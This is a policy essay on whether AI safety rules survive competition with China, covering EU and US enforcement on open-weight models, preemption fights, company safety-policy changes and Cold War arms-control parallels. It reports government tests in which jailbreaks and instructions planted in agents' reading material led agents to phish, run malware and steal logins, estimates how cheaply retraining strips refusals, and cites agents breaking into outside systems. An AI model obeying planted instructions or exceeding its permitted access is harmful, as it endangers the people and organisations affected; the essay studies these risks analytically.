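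The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety and about 20 got questions about copyright. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients but doesn't say which questions they got.

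A developer with no staff or assets in Europe could ignore such a letter. The Commission could fine it but would struggle to collect the money, and a Chinese court would have little reason to help. Enforcement would then depend on the European companies between the developer and its users. App stores can remove an app, and cloud companies can stop hosting a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the Union from its release and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes the model's provider and takes on the duties. This gives lawful businesses a strong reason to avoid a model whose developer won't cooperate, but it doesn't stop a private person from using a copy.

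### American rules

California's SB 53 treats American and foreign developers alike, but its compute threshold excludes a Chinese model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, no matter how many Californians use it. Unlike the EU, California does not require foreign developers to appoint a local representative, and its remedy is a financial penalty, not a recall.

Federal restrictions, by contrast, depend on where a model comes from. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published a July order that removes DeepSeek from the computer systems of civilian federal agencies. The order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek (Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*). The department was worried that sensitive data could end up in China, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump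 consensus* (2026). That concern is reasonable for a government, but it has little to do with whether a model will help someone make a weapon.

Private companies remain free to use Chinese models. In June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports that officials have also considered making American companies that host Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted a softer approach that creates just enough legal risk to deter regulated businesses. He warned against frightening the large cloud companies too, because startups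 would then turn to less reputable hosts. The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) suggests that the federal ban may already be deterring businesses to some extent.

### One model from release to use

DeepSeek sells access to its V4 Pro model and also publishes the weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran V4 on cloud chips in April 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Any company can do the same without sending DeepSeek any messages. An insurer in Munich, for example, could use the model this way to answer customers' questions.

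| Step | Who has duties under the AI Act | What happens to the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek publishes the weights | DeepSeek, with far more duties if the model poses systemic risk | The model refuses whatever DeepSeek trained it to refuse |
| A cloud company hosts a copy | DeepSeek is still the model's provider | The host can add filters or leave them out |
| Someone retrains the copy | The modifier, but usually only above a third of the original training compute | Retraining can remove the refusals |
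| The insurer launches its chatbot | The insurer, for the chatbot | The insurer chooses its own filters |
| The Commission has the model recalled | DeepSeek | Existing copies keep working |

The EU's rules are weakest on retraining. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that the Commission uses a threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute to decide when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider. That makes sense for a company that turns someone else's model into a much stronger one, but removing safeguards takes so little compute that it falls below the threshold.

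Take a model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time and took 10^25 operations to train. Training needs roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so retraining it on ten million tokens of obedient answers would take

6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 3 × 10^18 operations.

That is about a millionth of the threshold. The person who removed the safeguards would therefore have no duties as a model provider. DeepSeek would have those duties but couldn't control the altered copy.

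Once people have downloaded the weights, rules that rely on the developer's continuing control stop working for those copies. If someone runs a copy on their own server in Munich, DeepSeek can't close their account, filter their requests or install a correction. In its safety questions, the Commission asked how companies monitor the use of their models, and a developer of open weights can answer that only for its own service.

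Rules on the insurer still work. It must tell customers they are talking to a machine, and data protection law applies to their messages. If it later uses the model for a purpose the Act counts as high-risk, more duties will apply from December 2027. Running the model locally keeps customers' data off Chinese servers, unless the surrounding software sends it there. If someone uses the same model file at home to plan a crime, a regulator has no product to inspect, and only criminal law applies.

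### How widely the West uses Chinese models

The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. By then, Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads, and about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face were built on them. The article also cites a US government evaluation, which found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025.

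None of these figures measures the Chinese share of Western use. OpenRouter has customers worldwide and probably attracts those who care most about price, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. Download counts can be inflated by automated systems that download the same file many times, but they also miss copies that companies pass around internally. A product's users may never learn that it runs on Qwen.

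The numbers do show that developers now take Chinese models seriously. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers are building products on them. The models are cheap, and no government can switch off a copy that a company already has. The second advantage became more attractive in June, when the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. French President Emmanuel Macron warned soon afterwards that such a "switch" would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them.

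### Government tests of the safeguards

CAISI's main test of Chinese safeguards, published in September 2025, produced the jailbreak results that Anthropic cited in *2028* (94 per cent compliance for DeepSeek's R1-0528, 8 per cent for American models). A second experiment is more relevant to the Munich insurer. CAISI gave AI agents a task and planted hostile instructions in the material they had to read. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those running on American frontier models to obey the instructions, according to NIST. In the simulation, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. A company that uses such an agent puts itself at risk, so it has a reason to care about safeguards even if no law requires them.

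The comparison isn't entirely fair. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says that CAISI ran the models from their weights. CAISI couldn't have done this with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, whose weights are secret, so their developers' filters may have helped them. The results are also more than a year old, and DeepSeek may have improved since then. CAISI's 2026 report on V4 covers capability and cost but not safeguards.

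A test at release shows how a model responds to careless users and simple attacks. Better results would give a regulator only limited assurance about a model with open weights, because a determined user can retrain it to get around its refusals. This applies whichever country the model comes from, including to gpt-oss, an American open-weight model that CAISI also tested.

Chinese developers may also start with less safe models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* warns that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safety training. The forum is an industry body whose members want to stop the practice, but the mechanism is plausible, since a developer collecting answers about programming has no need to collect refusals of harmful requests.

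### What domestic rules still prevent

How much a domestic rule achieves despite leakage depends on who would do the harm.

Individuals who want help with something dangerous will often use whatever is easiest. Suppose a rule makes every domestic model safe, and an equally capable foreign model with no safeguards appears L months later. The danger lasts T months, until other defences are ready, and a share s of would-be offenders switch to the foreign model once it exists. If attempts are spread evenly over time, the rule prevents a share of the harm equal to

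1 − s × (1 − L / T).

CAISI put V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. With that lag and a danger lasting three years, the rule prevents 61 per cent of the harm if half the offenders switch to the foreign model once it catches up, 30 per cent if nine-tenths do, and 22 per cent if all do. These figures are too high because real safeguards are imperfect, but the rule would be worthless only if all offenders could switch immediately and did.

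For cyberattacks, s is probably close to 1, because professional criminals look for the best tool and many of them live abroad anyway. The rule mainly delays them. V4 solved an estimated 32 per cent of CAISI's hacking challenges, compared with 71 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a substantial gap remained in the spring of 2026. Each month of delay helps more here than with other kinds of misuse, because software fixed during the delay stays fixed. Banning Chinese open models at home would help much less. It wouldn't affect foreign attackers, and it could deprive defenders of a useful tool, since Hugging Face says open models can do better than commercial ones at cyber defence.

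Domestic rules can do almost nothing to prevent a foreign laboratory from losing control of its own system, apart from slowing a developer that copies domestic models. But the best-documented incidents of 2026 came from the United States. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists this case alongside the attack on Hugging Face, and reports that an Anthropic model entered the systems of three outside organisations.

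For Australia, OpenAI is a foreign developer. An Australian rule on AI products would not necessarily cover an agent acting from servers in another country, while an American rule on how laboratories confine and monitor their agents would protect Australians as well as Americans. Chinese laboratories publish less, so they may have had similar accidents without disclosing them. Even so, danger from abroad does not make safety rules pointless, because for most of the world it includes danger from American laboratories, which American rules could reduce.

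The EU faces the same problem. It sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about these incidents, but lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, probably because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. An agent can cause harm during that period even if it never becomes a product.

Domestic rules on AI developers are least effective against a hostile state, which can train its own models or use open-weight ones without keeping their safeguards. Requiring tests of American models for dangerous abilities has little effect on how the Chinese army uses Chinese models. Security rules that stop a hostile state from stealing a better model do help, as do measures such as the DeepSeek order, which limit what a foreign government might learn.

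### Would developers move?

Under a law like the AI Act, developers would gain very little by moving to countries with lighter rules, though opponents of regulation also warn that they will. A French company that moved to Dubai would have the same duties unless it stopped offering models to Europeans, and it might also have to appoint a representative in the Union.

If a ceiling on training compute applied only to data centres inside a country, a developer could train a model elsewhere and sell it at home, unless the law also covered imported models. Developers can therefore threaten to relocate more credibly over limits on development than over testing or disclosure requirements. A developer that moved would still need enough chips in its new location and the electricity to run them, and the US has most of the world's high-end AI compute.

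A developer's original home country may also stop it from moving its technology abroad. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its export control list. A Chinese company must now register before it transfers ownership or control of any of them to a foreign entity, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The American order against Anthropic's models in June also relied on export controls, so a developer trying to take its weights out of the US could face the same obstacle.

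There is little sign so far of frontier developers moving to escape safety law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed in California under SB 53, but the law is light, so this is weak evidence of how developers would respond to stricter rules. In Europe, companies have responded to regulation by releasing some products late or not at all, which disadvantages European users but does not involve developers relocating.

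### The Brussels effect

The opposite prediction is that strict rules will spread. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for EU rules becoming global standards because companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make separate products for Europe. Whether this happens depends largely on how easily a company can offer a separate version in Europe.

Developers can't easily train and test a model separately for each market. A developer that tests whether a model helps with biological weapons to satisfy EU regulators has also tested the model it sells in Texas, and any safety training will normally be in both. Along with its questions, Virkkunen's office sent companies guidance on how outside evaluation should work, which could influence how they test for every market. Labels, user notices and release dates are much easier to vary by market. A developer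 could also keep selling a model outside the European market after a recall under the AI Act.

The EU's bargaining power also depends on what a developer stands to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic have paying customers in Europe. Alibaba sells goods and cloud services there, so it can't easily ignore the Commission. A small laboratory that gives its weights away may have almost no European revenue at risk. The Brussels effect is therefore weakest for the developers whose models are hardest to keep out. A threat to shut out foreign models is also less convincing when there are few good European ones to replace them. Virkkunen calls faster development of European models the most important task.

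China's export controls may restrict Chinese open-weight models more than EU regulation can. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the thresholds in the draft controls include 10^26 operations of training compute, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on certain leaderboards. The controls would not cover access through websites and APIs. If the final rules stop Chinese laboratories from publishing their best weights, Western users will have to use those models through services the developer runs. The developer could then filter requests, and regulators would know whom to contact. However, users' data would be more likely to pass through Chinese servers, which the US government fears, and weights that people have already downloaded would remain in use.

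## How the argument has changed law in the US, the EU and the UK

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that the race argument has already weakened AI law. He gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief behind it, that a country should give up safety oversight to get ahead of its rivals and fix the problems once it has won. Politicians and companies have often made the argument since 2022, but it is harder to establish whether it changed any particular law, because officials usually act for several reasons and write down only some of them.

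### California's two bills

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, and asked for federal rules that would keep the US in the lead. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), OpenAI named China among US rivals in the letter. Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised any provision of the bill.

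Members of Congress also told Governor Gavin Newsom that it was unreasonable to expect developers to control what people do with their products, and that they worried about open-source software (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that technology companies, venture capital firms and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi lobbied him too. Newsom told a conference, "I want to maintain our dominance" (Los Angeles Times, *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, 2024).

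Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of large models. He mentioned no foreign rival, and he rejected the view that California has no role in regulating risks to national security. The law firm Covington notes that he had worried about the competitiveness of the state's AI industry, so he may have wanted to protect California's dominance as much as America's.

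Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. By then, the race argument had become more explicit. OpenAI (2025) had warned California that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit if their American competitors faced inconsistent standards. It asked readers to imagine the Space Race with California's aerospace industry tied up in regulation. But the company also favoured aligning California with standards that the US and the EU were adopting, so it was mainly objecting to separate state rules.

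In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) cited the lack of national AI safety standards as a reason for California to act, and promised to align the law with any federal standards that were at least as protective. In the veto message, he had boasted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) used the same figure as evidence that regulation and a thriving industry are compatible.

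The bill had changed more than Newsom's position had. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that earlier proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some systems, and that SB 53 requires neither. If the race argument affected Californian law, it probably helped make the rules lighter. Nobody can separate that effect from the effects of the companies' complaints about cost and the advice of the expert group Newsom appointed after the veto.

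### The repeal of Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office (Lewis Brisbois, *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*). Three days later, in a second order, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American AI "dominance". The second order (Federal Register, 2025) cites American leadership and the need for systems free of "ideological bias" as reasons for the change, but doesn't name China. In the accompanying fact sheet (quoted in Abiri), the White House called Biden's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership.

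The repeal needed no hearing or vote, so nobody had to show that the reporting duties had slowed any developer down. A later president could restore the duties just as easily.

### Overriding the states

Once the federal duties were gone, state law was the main obstacle for opponents of regulation, who have tried to override it in several ways since 2025.

| Date | Attempt | Result by the end of November 2026 |
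|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The House passed it, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | Federal AI standard in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | In force, but it repeals no state law |
| March 2026 | White House blueprint for a federal law | Congress has not enacted it |
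| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that federal law overrides some state rules | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a bill from both parties | One sponsor is rewriting it to protect stronger state laws |

China featured in this campaign from the beginning. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" in 2025, he said the US would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with "European-style regulations" (quoted in Abiri). In November, Trump asked Republicans to put a federal standard in the defence bill, according to Reason's *Donald Trump Tries To Override State AI Regulations via Executive Order* (2025). Without one, he wrote in a post, "China will easily catch us in the AI race" (quoted in ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*).

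A draft executive order leaked that month, and the White House apparently paused it while Congress considered the question (DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025)). Trump signed the final version on 11 December, after Congress had again failed to act. It contains the plainest statement of the race argument in any of these legal texts. According to the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", and American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win it. Trump also complained that fifty sets of rules are hard for startups to follow, that some states force ideological bias into models, and that some state laws reach beyond state borders.

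A president can't repeal a state law, so the order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the most "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.

The March blueprint was more specific about safety. Under it, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but could still enforce general laws against fraud and protect children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). That would remove rules like SB 53 but leave many consumer protections in place. Sacks defended the blueprint by saying that fifty state regimes would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race".

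Colorado was the first to retreat, replacing its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, the only example that Trump's order had named. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a much lighter replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Federal pressure probably contributed, but Colorado had already postponed the law in August 2025, months before the order. Because the law concerned discrimination, its replacement is little evidence of how rules on catastrophic risk will fare.

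States that were regulating catastrophic risk continued to do so. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order. As in California, the requirements became milder before they became law. The legislature's version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The final law mainly requires disclosure and incident reports, and caps the first fine at $1 million. Illinois has since passed its own disclosure law, SB 315.

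Members of Congress who want to override state AI laws have had to offer new federal duties in return. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. It would also have required the largest developers to admit independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). These duties were stricter than those in SB 53, which the draft would have displaced.

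Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed making it a minimum standard, so that stronger state laws would stay in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

### Trump's order on testing

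In the US, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity hours before the ceremony planned for 21 May 2026. Sheehan recounts that Trump explained the decision to reporters by saying that the US was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

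He signed a revised order twelve days later. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the two versions and finds two notable changes. The revised order added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom agencies must consult. It also lets the government have a model for up to 30 days, rather than up to 90, before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

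The race argument thus removed as much as 60 days from the testing period. But both versions are voluntary, so neither could have forced developers to wait. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump refuses to "stifle this innovation" and rules out any mandatory licence for new models. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to be covered. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order doesn't specify how to test these models for safety.

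The order was still a step towards oversight, which the administration had begun by abolishing. The administration changed course because the hacking abilities of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials. Competition with China weakened the response to this visible danger but did not stop officials from acting. Even after officials met the leading companies in August, the details remained unclear to outsiders because the government kept its rulebook private, which annoyed smaller laboratories (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

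### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Each company promised four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
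- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The heads of Microsoft and the chip-maker AMD attended but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). No court can enforce the promises, although Trump called them "morally binding". The accord provides for no common auditor or tests, so each company can choose its own (Business Standard's *US AI accord*).

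The accord doesn't fit the race argument well. At the signing, Trump repeated that there would be a winner and a loser, and "probably" no second place. Yet the companies accepted audits that no Chinese competitor had to match. They also called the controls critical "regardless of whether this is required of companies", and acknowledged that lawmakers might one day make them compulsory (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). They may have judged that the audits would take little time, or that signing would prevent stricter rules. Either way, they evidently didn't think that every safeguard had to wait until China adopted it too.

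### Promises that depend on competitors

Companies have also applied the race argument to their own safety policies. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and under its new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

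These changes are better evidence of the argument's influence than most of the legislative record, because the companies wrote the condition into their policies. But the competitor can be American, in which case a federal rule could bind both companies. A company that drops a unilateral promise because of competition has therefore given a good argument for a national law, at least until Chinese developers catch up.

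### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, with duties that start in stages. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were to start in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to postpone both sets of duties, and those for general-purpose models, for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were endangering Europe's ability to compete. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause.

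In November the Commission proposed a delay anyway, in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The final law moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and the duties for regulated products to August 2028. The main reason on record was practical. Europe's standards bodies hadn't finished writing the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and many countries hadn't appointed authorities to enforce the rules.

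This explanation is convincing because the EU kept in force the Act's bans on practices such as social scoring and its duties on general-purpose models. The Commission's power to enforce the duties on these models also began on schedule. If fear of losing the race had driven the delay, those duties would have been the obvious ones to postpone, since they apply to frontier developers and the companies had asked the EU to delay them.

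Competition still influenced the decision. Abiri cites the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which aimed to make Europe a global leader in AI and stressed competitiveness. But the unregulated rivals that worry Europe include the US, an ally, as well as China.

The United States was also putting pressure on the EU. In February 2025 Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. In August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, linked lower steel tariffs to changes in those rules when he visited Brussels in November, but the Commission had published its proposal by then. The American complaints were mostly about competition law, content rules and digital taxes, so trade pressure probably affected the AI Act's timetable less than the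 missing standards did.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After it won the election, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme, promised only to "seek to establish" suitable legislation. More than two years later the government had not introduced a frontier AI bill.

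The UK's AI bill never appeared, and there is no official reason on record. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and partly because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. That fear concerns investment rather than keeping a lead over China.

The same month, Britain and the US declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which about 60 countries signed, including China. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. This was close to a complaint that the declaration did too little about serious risks. The refusal changed no law, because signing would have imposed no duty on any developer. However, China's signature fits poorly with the claim that China always stays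 outside international agreements on AI.

### How much the argument explains

Abiri's thesis describes American political language well. He quotes OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House, in which the company warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and proposed voluntary cooperation in place of state rules. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. He also finds that Democrats use the same language, though they tend to add that good safeguards can support American leadership.

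Abiri overstates what happened to the law when he writes of a "systematic abandonment of safety oversight". While the argument was most prominent, three American states adopted rules for frontier developers and the EU began to enforce its own. He also treats different requests as examples of the same belief. In its submission, Anthropic asked for faster approval of energy projects, which a country can grant without giving up any AI safety, but it also asked for the government to be able to test any powerful model quickly.

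In the US, the argument has succeeded mostly where the president can act alone. Trump revoked Biden's order, signed the order against state laws and cancelled the May ceremony. The House passed the moratorium on state laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it almost unanimously, and no later attempt to override the states has become law. This suggests that the argument achieves less when its advocates need a majority in both houses, although the pattern may reflect Trump more than presidents in general, and senators had other reasons to defend the states' powers.

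Advocates of the argument have also applied it unevenly. Licensing records released in November 2026 show that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then. Officials have defended such sales as a way to keep China dependent on American technology. Still, fear of China alone is hard to accept as the reason a government would cancel a voluntary testing order to protect its lead while approving sales of the chips that lead depends on.

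Lobbying explains some of the difference. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, later put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. These sums show how much the companies care about the outcome, but not that money decided it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claimed that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue. Its estimate depends on its own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI. The association also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in 2026, but he signed it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for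 One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The burden of complying with many different state laws is a separate complaint, which would exist without China. The trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most of the bills have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The natural remedy is a single national rule, which could be strict or lenient. Matt Schruers, who runs the group, told a panel in December 2026 that overriding the states "for its own sake" was not the objective and that companies wanted a consistent national approach (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Citing China makes the complaint sound more urgent, and makes a request for uniform rules sound like a case for fewer rules.

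Positions on AI regulation have not strictly followed party lines. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was instrumental in defeating the moratorium that Trump wanted, according to WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Republican-led Texas has its own AI law. On the panel with Schruers, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia defended the states' right to act and objected to a three-year freeze, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." California's Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047.

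### What voters say

Public opinion has given legislators little reason to put speed first. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American technological leadership, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Nine per cent preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules.

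Respondents chose between rules and speed, the trade-off at the centre of the race argument, but the question didn't mention China overtaking the US. Some would probably have answered differently if it had. The question also combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried mainly about stolen personal data would have joined the 80 per cent.

Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. That figure is hard to interpret because a voter who blames a nearby data centre for their electricity bills, one who fears rogue AI and one who wants to beat China could all have given the same answer.

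## Weapons limits that a rival did not accept or did not keep

Long before the debate over AI, governments faced the argument that limiting their own weapons would let rivals get ahead, and some limited them anyway. This history is an imperfect guide to AI law because arms limits require states to go without a weapon, while most AI safety rules require developers to test or report. It is most relevant to a moratorium or a cap on training compute.

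### Germ weapons and the Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and said the US would destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. He did not make this conditional on Soviet action, although American officials suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, about which they knew little. The US, the Soviet Union and Britain then led negotiations on the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. It bans developing, making or storing such weapons but does not provide for inspections.

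The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

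For about two decades, then, a rival that did not observe the limit had germ weapons and the US did not. Even so, it is hard to name any loss of security that American germ weapons would have prevented. A country's own anthrax does not protect its people from another country's, and the convention allows the vaccines, masks and detectors that do. To deter a germ attack, the US needed a way to punish one, and it had thousands of nuclear warheads. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that he would respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons.

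The cheating did weaken American defences. Soviet scientists worked on antibiotic-resistant strains, and American doctors couldn't prepare for weapons they had never heard of. In a war, this ignorance might have killed a great many people. The convention allows defensive research, and better spying would have helped more than another arsenal, though an active American weapons programme might also have taught defenders what to expect. Because no war came, the outcome shows only that the US could do without these weapons in peacetime. The argument that it could also have done without them in wartime rests on untested reasoning about deterrence.

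Jonathan Tucker writes in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology) that Nixon had selfish reasons for giving up germ weapons. Secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale. Tucker finds it plausible that planners feared poorer hostile countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to the American nuclear arsenal. By giving them up, Nixon could suggest, misleadingly, that they weren't worth having. Tucker also points to criticism of the US for using herbicides in Vietnam.

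Nixon's announcement did not persuade Moscow. Ken Alibek, who was second in command at Biopreparat before he defected in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues thought it was a lie. In a stag hunt, a first step can win over a rival who sees it, but the Soviet leadership had no way to check that the United States had taken one.

### The missile gap

In the missile gap, the US made the opposite error and overestimated Soviet missile strength. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. In December, American intelligence agencies wrote that the Soviet ICBM programme had "an extremely high priority" and might already be a crash effort, according to an essay by the CIA (1975). John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the US was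 falling behind.

Soon after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, searched satellite photographs for the large Soviet launchers and found none, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had made a "sharp downward revision" in their estimate, to between 10 and 25 launchers, as the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows. The same new information supported the agencies' earlier figures for the medium-range missiles that threatened Europe.

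The US Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and thought the Soviets probably had about 50 launchers. He inferred this partly from their behavior, arguing that the USSR's "current aggressive foreign policy" pointed to a substantial force (*National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, 1961, published by the Office of the Historian). Two years later, another estimate published by the same office put the deployment of the first Soviet ICBM at four launchers in one place, so even the corrected 1961 figure was probably too high.

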